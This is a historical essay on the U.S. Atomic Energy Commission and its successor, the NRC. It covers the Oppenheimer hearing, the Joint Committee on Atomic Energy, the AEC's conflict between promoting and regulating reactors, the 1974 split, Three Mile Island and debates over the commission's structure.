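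A three-man board appointed by the AEC heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had also voted against him, four to one. Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell signed the majority opinion, which cited defects of character and his associations. They said they had not relied on his views about the bomb. Murray agreed with the result in a separate opinion, but called Oppenheimer disloyal. Only Smyth voted for Oppenheimer. He found no evidence that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret, and thought his long service was a better guide to his future conduct than old friendships.

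The commission could have avoided the question, because Oppenheimer's contract expired the next day. An official explanation for not doing so, reprinted in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, was that weapons scientists still consulted him and needed to know whether they could continue. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why the commission needed a trial of his whole career to decide.

The two sides were badly mismatched. Strauss had lost the commission's 1949 vote, in which the majority took much of its argument from Oppenheimer's committee. Five years later he headed the agency that drew up the charges, chose the hearing board, hired the lawyer who cross-examined Oppenheimer, and made the final decision. The FBI also passed Strauss reports of Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

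Some of the stories about the vote are less certain. *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, from the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, mentions another historian's suggestion that Strauss may have fixed one commissioner's vote. The notes also quote a former aide to Commissioner Murray, who recalled that by disloyalty Murray meant "not being on the team", rather than treason. If the aide remembered correctly, Murray judged Oppenheimer partly as a colleague who would not fall into line.

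In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. Her order did not try to decide whether he should have had a clearance.

The AEC had to guard its secrets, and someone had to judge who could be trusted with them. The problem was that the agency also judged whether its critics were fit to keep advising it. The clause limiting the president's power to remove commissioners did not protect advisers such as Oppenheimer, and an adviser without a clearance could not read the documents he was supposed to advise on.

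### What a secure seat was worth

Murray, an engineer whom Truman had appointed in 1950, is the best example of what for-cause removal did protect. He was no friend to Oppenheimer, but he often opposed Strauss. *The Thorn in the Admiral's Side*, in The Harvard Crimson, described him as the lone dissenter on almost every major decision about security, industry and bomb tests, and credited him with helping to undo Dixon-Yates. An official whom the president could fire at will would probably not have lasted four years in that role. But the protection lasted only until Murray's term ended in June 1957, when Eisenhower did not reappoint him.

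A commissioner with a secure seat had one vote on matters that the commission controlled, but no say over how many weapons the president ordered or how much money the Budget Bureau requested. A dissenter in an ordinary agency can publish his reasons and hope that newspapers or voters take them up, but a commissioner who objected to a secret programme could take his case to almost no one except the Joint Committee.

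### The committee that came to run the agency

The Joint Committee was fairly passive until the argument over the hydrogen bomb. The legal scholar Harold Green and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal dated the change to late 1949, when the committee began urging a cautious AEC to expand its programmes. They later called the committee "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies, draws on their work.

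The Joint Committee's power came first from information. It used the AEC's duty to keep it informed to demand papers early enough for its members to argue with the commissioners before a policy was settled. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and let the committee classify its own documents, which kept them from other members of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington, who had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, learned how many atomic weapons the country had only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

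The Joint Committee gained control over the AEC's money later. The 1946 Act gave the AEC permanent authority to run its programmes, so it needed annual appropriations but no annual law approving its work. From 1954 it needed the Joint Committee to authorize new construction and purchases of land. Congress widened this requirement in 1957 and in 1963 extended it to everything the agency did. The committee also used authorization bills to start projects that the administration opposed. When the House and Senate disagreed about a bill, members of the Joint Committee met to settle the difference.

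The committee could often block a decision without passing a law. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain proposals to it and wait, usually for thirty days, to give Congress time to object. The Dixon-Yates contract was subject to a rule of this kind. The committee seldom needed to block a proposal this way, because the AEC generally consulted it first. The Supreme Court ended the formal version of this power, the legislative veto, in 1983.

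Members' long service made all of these powers more useful. A seat on the Joint Committee did not count against a senator's other assignments, so few members had a reason to leave. Senators Richard Russell and Bourke Hickenlooper and Representatives Chet Holifield and Melvin Price all joined in 1946 and were still on the committee in 1961, when the AEC got its fifth chairman. The committee also had about twenty staff, when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks.

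The rest of Congress usually followed the committee's recommendations, partly because it knew so little. Many members of Congress still felt inadequately informed about the subjects the committee handled in 1974, according to a White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

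In return, the committee defended the AEC in its early years against the House Appropriations Committee, once keeping the Senate in session until dawn to win a compromise on the agency's budget. But this support was conditional, as became clear under Strauss, who was also Eisenhower's personal adviser on atomic energy. He withheld some information from the committee, saying that his advice to the president was confidential. Anderson, who chaired the committee from 1955, never forgave him. Strauss turned down another term in 1958, and when Eisenhower nominated him as Secretary of Commerce the next year, Anderson led the campaign that defeated him in the Senate by 49 votes to 46.

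His successor at the AEC, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency. He then repeatedly sided with the committee, even against Eisenhower's budget policy.

I doubt that the commissioners' protection from removal by the president explains much of the committee's power over the AEC. That power came from secrecy, money and exclusive control over atomic legislation, and the AEC would have needed the committee's bills even if the president could have dismissed every commissioner at will. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* argued that protecting independent agencies from the president makes them depend on Congress. McCone's record fits that argument, since a commissioner who owed little to the president had less reason to defend the president's budget.

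The Navy is a useful comparison because its civilian leaders had no protection from dismissal. The committee nevertheless rescued the first nuclear submarine from senior officers who opposed it, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, had so much influence with the committee's members and staff that Symington was shocked.

Disagreement among the committee's members could loosen its hold on the AEC. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the agency's staff without the committee's approval, though the committee had always expected to be asked for it. Some members were angry but others admired her for it, and the reorganization went ahead.

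## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power?

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and directed the AEC to both regulate and encourage them. Over the next twenty years no accident at a licensed power reactor killed a member of the public, but the AEC lost so much trust over safety that Congress abolished it in 1974.

### One law, two jobs

Hardly anyone in 1954 thought the United States needed nuclear electricity soon. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, by the NRC historians Walker and Wellock (2010), traces the government's hurry to develop it mainly to the Cold War. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would be first to offer the world working nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to show that nuclear energy had uses besides bombs.

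The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors, though the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. The Act also introduced the two-step licensing and the undefined "adequate protection" standard that the NRC later inherited. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) found little discussion of the dangers in the Act's legislative history, and little sign that anyone doubted the AEC could handle them. George Norris, the Joint Committee's counsel, had copied the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which covered radio stations.

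Legislators paid more attention to who would run the commission. An early draft made the chairman its "principal officer". Commissioner Thomas Murray objected that this could lead to a one-man commission under Lewis Strauss. Congress therefore gave all five members equal responsibility and authority, which Murray put to good use two years later.

The AEC began promoting nuclear power in January 1955. It offered to do research for companies that would pay to build reactors, to subsidize some of their own research and to waive fuel charges for seven years. Utilities responded cautiously, and Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build reactors itself. Their bill for six pilot plants passed the Senate in July 1956 and failed in the House by twelve votes. Every private reactor that went ahead therefore helped the AEC defend its policy of relying on private companies. Commissioner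 Willard Libby had already said the agency's great worry was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

### The Fermi reactor

The AEC had consulted outside experts on reactor safety since 1947. In 1953 it merged two of its panels to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which had no legal status and reported privately to the agency.

The committee's hardest case came in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company, a group of utilities led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, later named the plant after Enrico Fermi. The reactor was a fast breeder, which makes at least as much fuel as it uses by turning uranium-238 into plutonium with spare neutrons. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on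 contact with air or water.

Engineers had very little experience with such machines. Most of it came from a small experimental breeder in Idaho, where part of the core had melted during a test in November 1955. Under some conditions, that reactor's chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter, whereas designers want it to slow down.

On 6 June 1956 the ACRS wrote that there was "insufficient information" to assure the AEC that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It asked for a much larger research programme and doubted that even this would produce answers by the company's planned start date. Some members wanted a full prototype at a remote site first. Harvey Brooks, who headed the subcommittee on fast reactors, thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk to accept.

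The public learned of these doubts by accident. On 28 June Strauss, trying to convince a House subcommittee that private industry was making progress, mentioned that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Murray read the ACRS's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, about the letter. The AEC offered Anderson's committee a copy on condition that it stay confidential, but refused to give one to Michigan's governor.

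The AEC's own staff were more optimistic, because the company had promised to carry out many of the tests the ACRS wanted. In early August the commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," and explained that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important programme. At his urging, the commissioners added the word "conditional" to the permit.

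Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the ACRS, told his colleagues a week later that he didn't think the AEC had gone against their advice, since it had tied the project to a bigger research programme. He called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". The committee had mainly objected to running the reactor near two cities before the evidence was available, and the AEC had only allowed the company to build it. But it is much harder to refuse an operating licence once a plant is finished than to refuse a construction permit before work begins.

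Anderson was furious and ordered his staff to study the AEC's licensing. They considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, in August 1957 Congress made the ACRS a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC opposed all three changes. Harold Price, who ran its licensing, argued that publication would make safety reports less candid. His worry was reasonable, but Vance had come to think that secrecy left the public relying solely on the AEC's word. The AEC gave way because Anderson had attached the reforms to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

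Several labour unions meanwhile challenged the Fermi permit. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a Michigan Law Review note, the AEC held formal hearings and reaffirmed the permit in 1959, but a federal appeals court set it aside. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the AEC in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, and that the agency could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions of dollars, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public.

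The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium, and two of the 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. Operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The zirconium came from a lining that the builders had added late, as a precaution against a meltdown. Brooks had warned in 1956 that new reactors always produced surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail". The plant ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972. The accident supports the ACRS's view that the technology was immature, but it also gives the AEC some support, because the containment building worked and the operators responded properly.

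### What would the worst accident cost?

The insurance bill dealt with a different obstacle to private nuclear power. Insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but possibly far less than the damage from a bad accident. A General Electric manager told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress provided more coverage.

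In March 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study better known as WASH-740. It considered a reactor about thirty miles from a large city. For the worst case, in which half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped in unfavourable weather, WASH-740 estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Nobody really knew how likely a major release was. The experts consulted for the study put the yearly chance for one reactor somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

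Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government would pay up to $500 million per accident on top of the private insurance, and the companies would owe nothing beyond the combined $560 million. That total was 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case. According to Walker and Wellock, Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because it had no reliable way to estimate the damage.

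Chet Holifield, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, had dissented from an earlier version of the bill in 1956. He argued that if hard-headed insurers would not cover the full risk, Congress should not take "blind risks with human lives" near cities. He wanted the government to build the first reactors itself, at isolated sites. The Act's defenders could answer that without it, victims of a disaster would have been left with claims against a bankrupt utility. The Act did guarantee victims some money, but Walker and Wellock judge that it was meant largely to promote nuclear power.

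As the Act neared its expiry in 1967, the AEC asked Brookhaven to update WASH-740 for the much bigger reactors that companies were designing. The work, done in 1964 and 1965, produced higher estimates of up to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC never published the update, and released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. The agency had some reason to be cautious, because the calculation assumed that the safety systems had failed and gave no reliable estimate of how likely that was. But WASH-740 had the same weakness, and the AEC had published it when Congress was considering insurance that the agency wanted.

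### Critics, judges and the environment

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and thirty-one in 1967, many of them at least four times as large as any then operating. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew roughly sevenfold. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than eighteen months, and utilities complained bitterly.

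In 1969 the AEC also came under attack from the other side. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a California laboratory that the agency funded, estimated that there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if every American received the average radiation dose that the AEC permitted for the population. They later raised the estimate to 32,000, and Gofman called the AEC's standard "legalized murder".

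Most radiation experts thought these estimates far too high. Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the effects of large doses, and had assumed that the whole country would receive the dose permitted at a plant's fence, which was impossible. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases. The AEC had the stronger scientific case, but plants could stay below the limits so easily that the limits did little to restrict releases. In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design objectives that would cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce them.

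The following month the AEC lost a court case over its environmental rules. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions. The AEC took eleven months to issue its rules for doing so. Its staff would write an environmental statement for each plant, but licensing boards would ignore the statement unless somebody raised an objection. Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation at hearings announced before 4 March 1971. If another agency certified that a plant met that agency's environmental standards, the boards had to accept the certificate. Plants that already had construction permits would get no environmental review until their owners applied to operate them.

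Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland challenged these four restrictions. The D.C. Circuit sent the rules back to be rewritten in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The judges wrote that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act", and called the fourteen-month delay before boards had to consider the environment "shocking". The AEC had justified the delay as a way to avoid holding up urgently needed power plants.

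James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He wanted it to act mainly as a referee. No previous chairman had talked to the industry like that, but the AEC was still spending heavily to develop the fast breeder reactor.

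### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. The AEC had long treated the containment building as a final barrier that would hold even if emergency cooling failed. In 1966 the ACRS pressed the AEC to reconsider, since bigger cores produce more heat and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings to match. A task force reported in October 1967 that a molten core could break through the containment. Public safety now depended much more on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

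The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose, but the project kept falling behind schedule. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers there ran smaller preliminary experiments. They heated a nine-inch model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a simulated break, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant's path, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

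The experiments showed that engineers could not yet predict how emergency cooling would perform in a power plant, a serious problem because utilities were already building dozens of large ones. The model differed too much from a real reactor, whose core was twelve feet long, to establish that the cooling would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and even withheld them from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it issued interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate.

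The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". The AEC held a single national hearing to avoid fighting over the same question at every plant. The hearing opened in January 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own people. Two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, warned in 1971 that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to make it a clear basis for licensing. Researchers at Oak Ridge, one of the agency's national laboratories, also had doubts. The hearings made these disagreements front-page news after AEC officials had spent two years assuring the public that the cooling systems would work.

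In December 1973 the AEC issued a final rule that lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and set stricter requirements for the calculations companies had to submit. Walker and Wellock describe the changes as small but important. When the delayed Idaho reactor ran a loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the engineers had predicted. The AEC's optimism about emergency cooling was therefore probably right, but the agency had no good evidence for it in 1971.

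### Was the dual mandate to blame?

The AEC had a respectable defence. It had few precedents to follow, and in 1955 engineers were still unsure how radiation would affect reactor materials or how much stress the metals could bear. It built a safety research programme from nothing and sponsored hundreds of small experiments. Its staff demanded backup equipment and assumed the worst probable conditions when judging a design. They became more demanding as reactors grew larger, and informally ruled out plants in city centres. One utility executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition", which suggests that the AEC didn't simply do whatever the industry wanted.

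Inexperience explains much of what went wrong. No agency could have known in 1956 whether the Fermi reactor would be safe, or in 1971 whether emergency cooling would work. The staff were so overloaded that a regulator with no other job might also have mishandled the environmental law. Congress created the option of building first and settling safety questions later when it wrote the two-step procedure into the 1954 Act.

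But the AEC also made choices that are hard to explain without its promotional role. It diverted money from the Idaho test reactor and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, over the complaints of the ACRS and its own regulatory staff. A separate regulator might have been just as short of money, but it would not have diverted safety funds to developing its own reactor.

The dispute over warm water shows the AEC's conflict of interest even more clearly. Power plants return heated cooling water to rivers and lakes, where it can harm fish, and in the 1960s nuclear plants discharged more heat than coal plants of the same size. The AEC said it had legal authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills to give it authority over heat, the AEC opposed them unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that the cost of cooling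 equipment would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage, which should not be a safety regulator's concern.

It is harder to tell how much of the AEC's secrecy came from its dual mandate. The agency had become secretive through its weapons work, and Strauss resisted releasing ACRS reports partly because Congress might then ask for papers on bomb tests. An agency with the same habits but no promotional duties might well have withheld the Fermi letter. But weapons secrecy does not explain why the AEC hid the Idaho results. Walker and Wellock report that utilities and the Joint Committee were then pressing the AEC to license plants faster, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The agency wanted to settle the safety question before a public debate could slow reactor orders.

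The dual mandate therefore looks like the main reason the AEC handled uncertainty so badly, though it did not cause the uncertainty. When the evidence was incomplete, the commissioners tended to give reactors the benefit of the doubt. In 1961 they had removed the regulatory staff from the control of the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes, but the five commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and regulation.

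The Joint Committee was at least as keen on nuclear power as the AEC was, so separating promotion from regulation earlier would not have removed all the pressure. By the 1973 oil embargo, supporters of nuclear power who wanted faster licensing and critics who wanted stricter regulation agreed on splitting the agency.

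## What did the 1974 split change?

The split created a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with no duty to promote American nuclear power. The NRC kept the AEC's licensing staff, rules and safety standard, so much less changed inside the agency. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and investigators found faults that had little to do with promotion. Two official inquiries then recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator.

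### An energy bill with a regulator attached

President Nixon first tried to combine the government's scattered energy programmes in 1971, with a plan that left the AEC in charge of its own. In June 1973 he proposed breaking up the AEC, moving its laboratories to a new energy research agency and its licensing to a separate commission. Arab states cut off oil exports to the United States that October. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency separately from the rest of his reorganization so that it would pass sooner.

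The regulator was almost an afterthought. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in its report on the bill, complained that the administration would only have renamed the AEC and left its regulatory division unchanged. Even in the final *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the statement of purpose has two paragraphs on energy before one sentence in which Congress finds that licensing should be separate from the AEC's other work.

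So few people defended the AEC because it had lost credibility. A blog post by the NRC (2014) quotes a congressman who said the agency was "falling apart". The senators were also thinking about growth. The AEC projected that the country's 43 reactors would become 1,000 by the year 2000 and supply 60 per cent of its electricity. In fiscal 1974 regulation received $54 million of the $386 million that the AEC budgeted for developing and regulating civilian reactors, and the committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The projection was far too high, since the country has never had many more than 100 reactors, but at the time it gave even keen supporters of nuclear power a reason to want a bigger regulator.

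### What moved and what stayed

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The AEC's reactor development, laboratories and weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which also took over coal research from the Interior Department and some solar and geothermal work. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

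The NRC took over the AEC's licensing and related regulatory work. Congress kept the AEC's arrangement of five equal commissioners with five-year terms and for-cause removal, and added a limit of three commissioners from any one party. AEC commissioners who moved to the NRC were exempt from that limit until their AEC terms ended.

Congress put a single administrator in charge of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the development agency, and included no clause limiting the president's power to dismiss him. The same statute put five commissioners in charge of the regulator, the NRC.

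The senators strengthened the regulatory half. Safety research had belonged to the AEC's development side, which made it easier to divert the money to the breeder reactor. The NRC now had its own research office, which was the main reason its expected budget for fiscal 1975 was more than double what the AEC had spent on regulation the year before. However, the development agency, ERDA, kept nearly all the laboratories, so the NRC had to hire them from it. A separate office took over the protection of nuclear materials after an internal AEC study found existing safeguards "entirely inadequate" to stop thieves from taking material for a bomb. Congress also made company directors and responsible officers liable to fines if they knowingly failed to report a serious safety defect.

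The NRC could license some of the government's own facilities, including high-level waste stores and demonstration reactors that supplied a power grid, but not weapons plants. ERDA, and later the Department of Energy, ran those plants and judged their safety, so the dual mandate continued after the AEC was abolished in the part of the programme least visible to the public. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the weapons plants until 1988, and that board could only make recommendations.

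Little changed for reactor applicants on the day the NRC opened. Nearly all its staff came from the AEC's regulatory division, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The licensing boards transferred intact, and the regulations stayed in force. "Adequate protection" was still the legal test because Congress had not changed that part of the 1954 Act. The same few manufacturers and utilities still held most of the information about how their plants behaved.

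The NRC's continuity with the AEC was partly deliberate. Dozens of plants were under construction, and an agency with new staff and new rules would have taken years to start working. But the staff who moved to the NRC also kept their old habits. The AEC had judged a reactor mainly by its design, before it began operating, and the NRC largely did the same.

The end of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy may have mattered as much for the regulator's independence as the split did. Several of the committee's longest-serving members had retired by the start of 1977, and younger members of Congress disliked its secrecy and its enthusiasm for reactors. The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that September. Its work went to several committees in each chamber, some led by people much less supportive of nuclear power. The NRC had previously dealt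 with one powerful committee that supported it, wrote its laws and expected it to license plants quickly. It now had several overseers who disagreed with one another, which gave it more freedom but less political support.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing decay heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

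Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically and would probably have saved the core, but a gauge made the system look too full, so the operators cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. Nobody ordered a general evacuation, though the governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave.

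The AEC's long hearings on emergency cooling had been about a large pipe break. The accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak. The emergency cooling system worked, but operators reduced its flow because their training had not prepared them for what they saw.

The operators at Three Mile Island might have been prepared, because the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. NRC staff investigated, but the agency did not warn operators at other plants about the mistake. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. It reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had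 mostly thought them unimportant, given the way it licensed and assessed designs.

The emergency went badly for the commissioners. On the third day NRC officials misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told the governor that it was unnecessary. Hendrie complained to his colleagues that he and the governor were like two blind men staggering around making decisions. President Carter wanted one person in charge at the site, so Harold Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor office, went there as his representative and in practice served as a single administrator for the week.

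In *Three Mile Island* (2004), Samuel Walker, the NRC's longtime historian, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

### What the two inquiries recommended

Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979. The NRC's commissioners hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to run a second inquiry, which finished in January 1980.

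Kemeny and his colleagues blamed the plant's operators and the company, Metropolitan Edison, but they also blamed the rules. The company's training met the NRC's standards, which they called "shallow", according to Time's *Energy* (1979). The NRC proposed fining the company $155,000, the most the law allowed, for an accident that had destroyed a new reactor. Congress raised the limits the next year. Kemeny and his colleagues also thought that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived among the regulators. This finding comes closest to judging the split, and it suggests that removing the promotional duty from the statute did not by itself change how the staff thought.

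But their main complaint about the NRC was poor management. Its offices hardly shared what they knew, and the agency was so busy licensing new plants that it learned little from those already running. Rogovin went further and concluded that the NRC was not managed at all.

The Senate helped cause this. Its Government Operations Committee thought the AEC's director of regulation was too powerful, and wanted the heads of reactor safety, materials and research to be equals with direct access to the commissioners. The final Act let those three report directly to the commission. Congress made the chairman the NRC's chief executive in 1975, but office heads could still take their disagreements to the five commissioners, who had equal votes.

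The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended replacing the NRC's five-member commission with an independent agency in the executive branch, led by a single administrator from outside the NRC. The administrator would serve "a substantial term" that did not match the president's, but "at the pleasure of the President". The president could therefore remove the administrator at any time, so the term created only an expectation of continuity. Rogovin also recommended a single administrator answerable to the president, along with an independent board to investigate accidents.

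Kemeny's proposal would have left the administrator with no protection from the White House, but it sought independence through experts whom the administrator could not ignore. An oversight committee of up to fifteen people would have reported to both the president and Congress. The ACRS would have gained new powers to join licensing hearings as a party, start the process of making a safety rule, and require the agency to respond formally to anything it submitted.

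### Carter's compromise

In December 1979 Carter accepted most of Kemeny's recommendations but kept the NRC's commission. He replaced Hendrie as chairman, though Hendrie kept his seat. A president could reorganize agencies by submitting a plan to Congress, but the law did not let him abolish an independent regulatory commission that way, so Kemeny's proposal to do so would have needed a new statute. Carter could, however, use such a plan to redistribute powers within the NRC.

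President Carter's Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 took effect that October and still appears in the U.S. Code as a note to the section that established the NRC. The commissioners jointly kept authority over policy, rules, orders and the decisions in individual cases, and a majority could decide whether a matter belonged to them when this was unclear. Nearly everything else went to the chairman. The three office heads, who had reported directly to the commission, now reported to a staff director, who reported to the chairman. In an emergency at a licensed plant, the chairman could act alone but had to keep the other commissioners informed as far as possible and report to them fully afterwards.

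| Question | 1974 Act | Kemeny's proposal, 1979 | Carter's plan, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides policy? | Five equal commissioners | One administrator | Five equal commissioners |
| Who runs the staff? | The commissioners, through office heads with direct access to them | The administrator | The chairman, through a staff director |
| Who acts in an emergency? | The commissioners | The administrator | The chairman alone |
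| Can the president dismiss them? | Only for stated faults | At any time | Commissioners only for stated faults, but the chairman can lose the chairmanship at any time |

President Carter separately set up an oversight committee by executive order. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gained less than the Kemeny Commission had wanted. The NRC committed to answering the ACRS's proposals for new rules in writing, but did not make the ACRS a party to licensing hearings.

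The NRC also made a more practical change by stationing its own inspectors at the plants. It had approved a resident inspector programme in 1977 and was still introducing it when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The plant had no resident inspector, and the first NRC team arrived from a regional office about six hours after the pumps stopped. After the accident, the NRC extended the programme to every operating site. Residents live nearby, can go almost anywhere in the plant and report to the NRC's regional office. The agency moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Resident inspectors can't prevent every equipment failure, but the programme did shift some of the NRC's attention from reviewing plants on paper to overseeing their operation, where the AEC's methods had been weakest.

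### Five heads or one?

The Kemeny and Rogovin reports had a strong management case for a single administrator. Five commissioners with equal authority can't easily run a staff of thousands, let alone manage an emergency, and each can blame the other four when something goes wrong. A president who can appoint and dismiss a single administrator will also find it hard to deny responsibility for the results.

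Delay remained a problem after the split. Stein notes that the NRC's votes slowed between mid-2016 and mid-2018, when it had only three commissioners. At that size, any commissioner can block a decision by not voting, because the other two can't make a quorum. Stein calls this a pocket veto and thinks it is becoming more common. He also describes a 2017 cyber security rule that the commissioners did not act on for years and then withdrew in 2025. Voters can't blame any one person for a delay like that.

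A single administrator, however, is easier to pressure than a commission. A White House that wants a reactor approved has to persuade or replace only one person, and nobody of equal rank can object. Thomas Murray could tell a congressional committee about the Fermi reactor's safety problems because he had his own seat on the AEC. An administrator's deputy who did the same would probably lose their job.

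The best evidence on Carter's compromise comes from 2011, when Gregory Jaczko was chairman. The other four commissioners wrote to President Obama's chief of staff, accusing Jaczko of intimidating the staff and the ACRS. Congressional Democrats defended him, and by Stein's account the White House quietly pressed him to resign but left the problem unresolved for seven more months. A strong chairman can evidently misuse the post. But under Kemeny's design, the complaints would have had to come from subordinates, and a president who liked the administrator could have ignored them more easily.

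Carter's division of the work therefore seems better than either extreme. Rules and contested licences benefit from argument and can usually wait for a vote, while staff management and emergencies need someone in charge. But the commission was worth its delays only if its members could disagree with a president and keep their seats. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* seems likely to apply to the NRC. If it does, a president will be able to dismiss commissioners as easily as the administrator Kemeny proposed, and the NRC will lack the stronger ACRS he wanted alongside that administrator.

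## Did the industry capture the Nuclear Regulatory Commission?

Congress gave the NRC no duty to promote nuclear power, but the companies that built and ran reactors still had good reasons to influence their regulator. Industry pressure, much of it through Congress, has probably made the NRC too reluctant to demand expensive improvements at plants that are already running. Critics have long claimed that the industry captured the agency, which goes further than the evidence supports.

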